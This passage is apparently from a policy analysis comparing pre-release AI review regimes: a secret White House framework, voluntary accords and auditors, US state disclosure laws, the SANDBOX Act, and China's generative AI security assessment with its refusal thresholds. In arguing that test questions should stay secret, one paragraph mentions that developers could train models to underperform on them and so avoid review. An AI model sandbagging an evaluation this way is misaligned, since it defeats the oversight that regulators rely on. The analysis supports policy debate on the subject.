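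In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They accepted that the government may need to keep some parts confidential, but argued that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could encourage regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. Semafor reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, and that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued under freedom-of-information law to obtain the framework.

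Stan (2026) also argues, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that secrecy hurts competition. This is plausible because a company that knows the review threshold can plan its tests, staff and launch date around it, while a rival that doesn't may discover late in development that officials want to see its model. Knowing the threshold matters most to developers that publish weights, because they need to know the government's concerns before they publish. There is no public evidence yet that a particular small company has lost business this way.

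There is good reason to keep the exact test questions secret. If developers knew them, they could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help attackers. The government could still publish which abilities it measures, how long a review may take, who makes the decision and what a company can do if it disagrees. Similarly, American drug companies know what evidence the FDA expects without knowing how their trials will turn out.

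Publishing these rules would also let outsiders check whether a limited release is a test. Without published rules, officials could restrict one model because of its risks and another because they dislike its developer. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for Lawfare, gives the example of a government that names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. Conner presents this as hypothetical, and nobody has shown that it happened. He adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether participating companies can share models with foreign governments.

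### The September accord and state laws

On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

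Under the timetable, the auditors should arrive a month before the standards. They can use that month to learn how a company works, but a clean audit won't mean much until everyone knows what the auditors are checking. The December steps also concern how companies manage risk in general. They don't require a test of any particular model or give anyone the power to stop its release.

Three states have passed compulsory rules, though these mainly cover disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will impose similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, give them only 72 hours to report an incident and fine them up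 to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval, but they can still help a regulator that wants to use the two-stage policy. Incident reports show how systems behave after release, which is the evidence the regulator needs to decide whether to withdraw one. A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was $17 billion in one quarter of 2026. The duty to publish a framework probably influences such a company more, because journalists, customers and courts can compare what it promised with what it did.

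### The SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a sandbox only in the sense of relaxing rules. A company could apply to the White House's science and technology office for a waiver from federal regulations that impeded its AI product. The application would have to describe the possible harms and how the company planned to limit them. The agency responsible for each rule would review the request. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

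The bill would not require a cap on users. A company would have no reason to apply unless a federal rule was holding it back, so the bill would do the most for AI in heavily regulated fields such as medicine, aviation and finance, and very little for a general chatbot.

When an old rule requires a human to do a task, a supervised waiver can still be a good way to find out whether an AI system would do it more safely. The worked examples suggest that the agency could make the waiver more like a test by limiting the number of people exposed and setting out in advance which results would end it. Ten years is far too long for a test of one system, because AI models become obsolete so quickly, and a waiver of that length amounts to a different rule for one company.

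Europe's sandboxes relax the rules less than the American bill would. A participant that makes an honest mistake is protected from fines, but it must still meet the AI Act's requirements once it launches its product. Under the American bill, a company could lawfully sell its product to the public without meeting the waived rules.

### China's assessment before launch

China comes closest to compulsory testing followed by approval. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

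The provider first tests its own model or pays somebody else to do so. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can question the company and run its own tests before the national office decides. This is formally a filing, and the Chinese term differs from the one for a licence, but a company that needs the filing doesn't launch without it. Both governments deny that they license models, but the Chinese requirement is in a published rule, and companies know that it applies to them.

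Providers also know roughly what counts as a pass. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from a national standards committee, calls for providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions from the bank, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The two refusal limits cover both errors that a regulator has to balance, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

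Unlike a beta test, these tests do not require anyone outside the company and the government to use the model, so they are a form of red-teaming with a fixed list of questions. A sample of 1,000 is also poorly suited to finding rare disasters. Even if every answer were acceptable, the failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and the rule allows 100 failures.

The regulator also defines harm very differently from the economic theory. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. Discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights come later. The theory counts benefits to users in full, but a model that gave accurate answers about Chinese politics could fail the regulator's assessment because those answers were useful.

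Baidu's Ernie Bot comes closer to the full two-stage sequence. Baidu released the chatbot to invited users in March 2023 and, with official approval, opened it to everyone on 31 August, shortly after the new measures took effect. But Baidu chose to start with a limited release before the measures existed, and the measures did not require officials to base their approval decision on what happened to the invited users.

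After launch, the authorities can order a provider to correct its service, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore face more scrutiny for opening a hosted chatbot than for posting a model's weights abroad, even though the weights are harder to withdraw.
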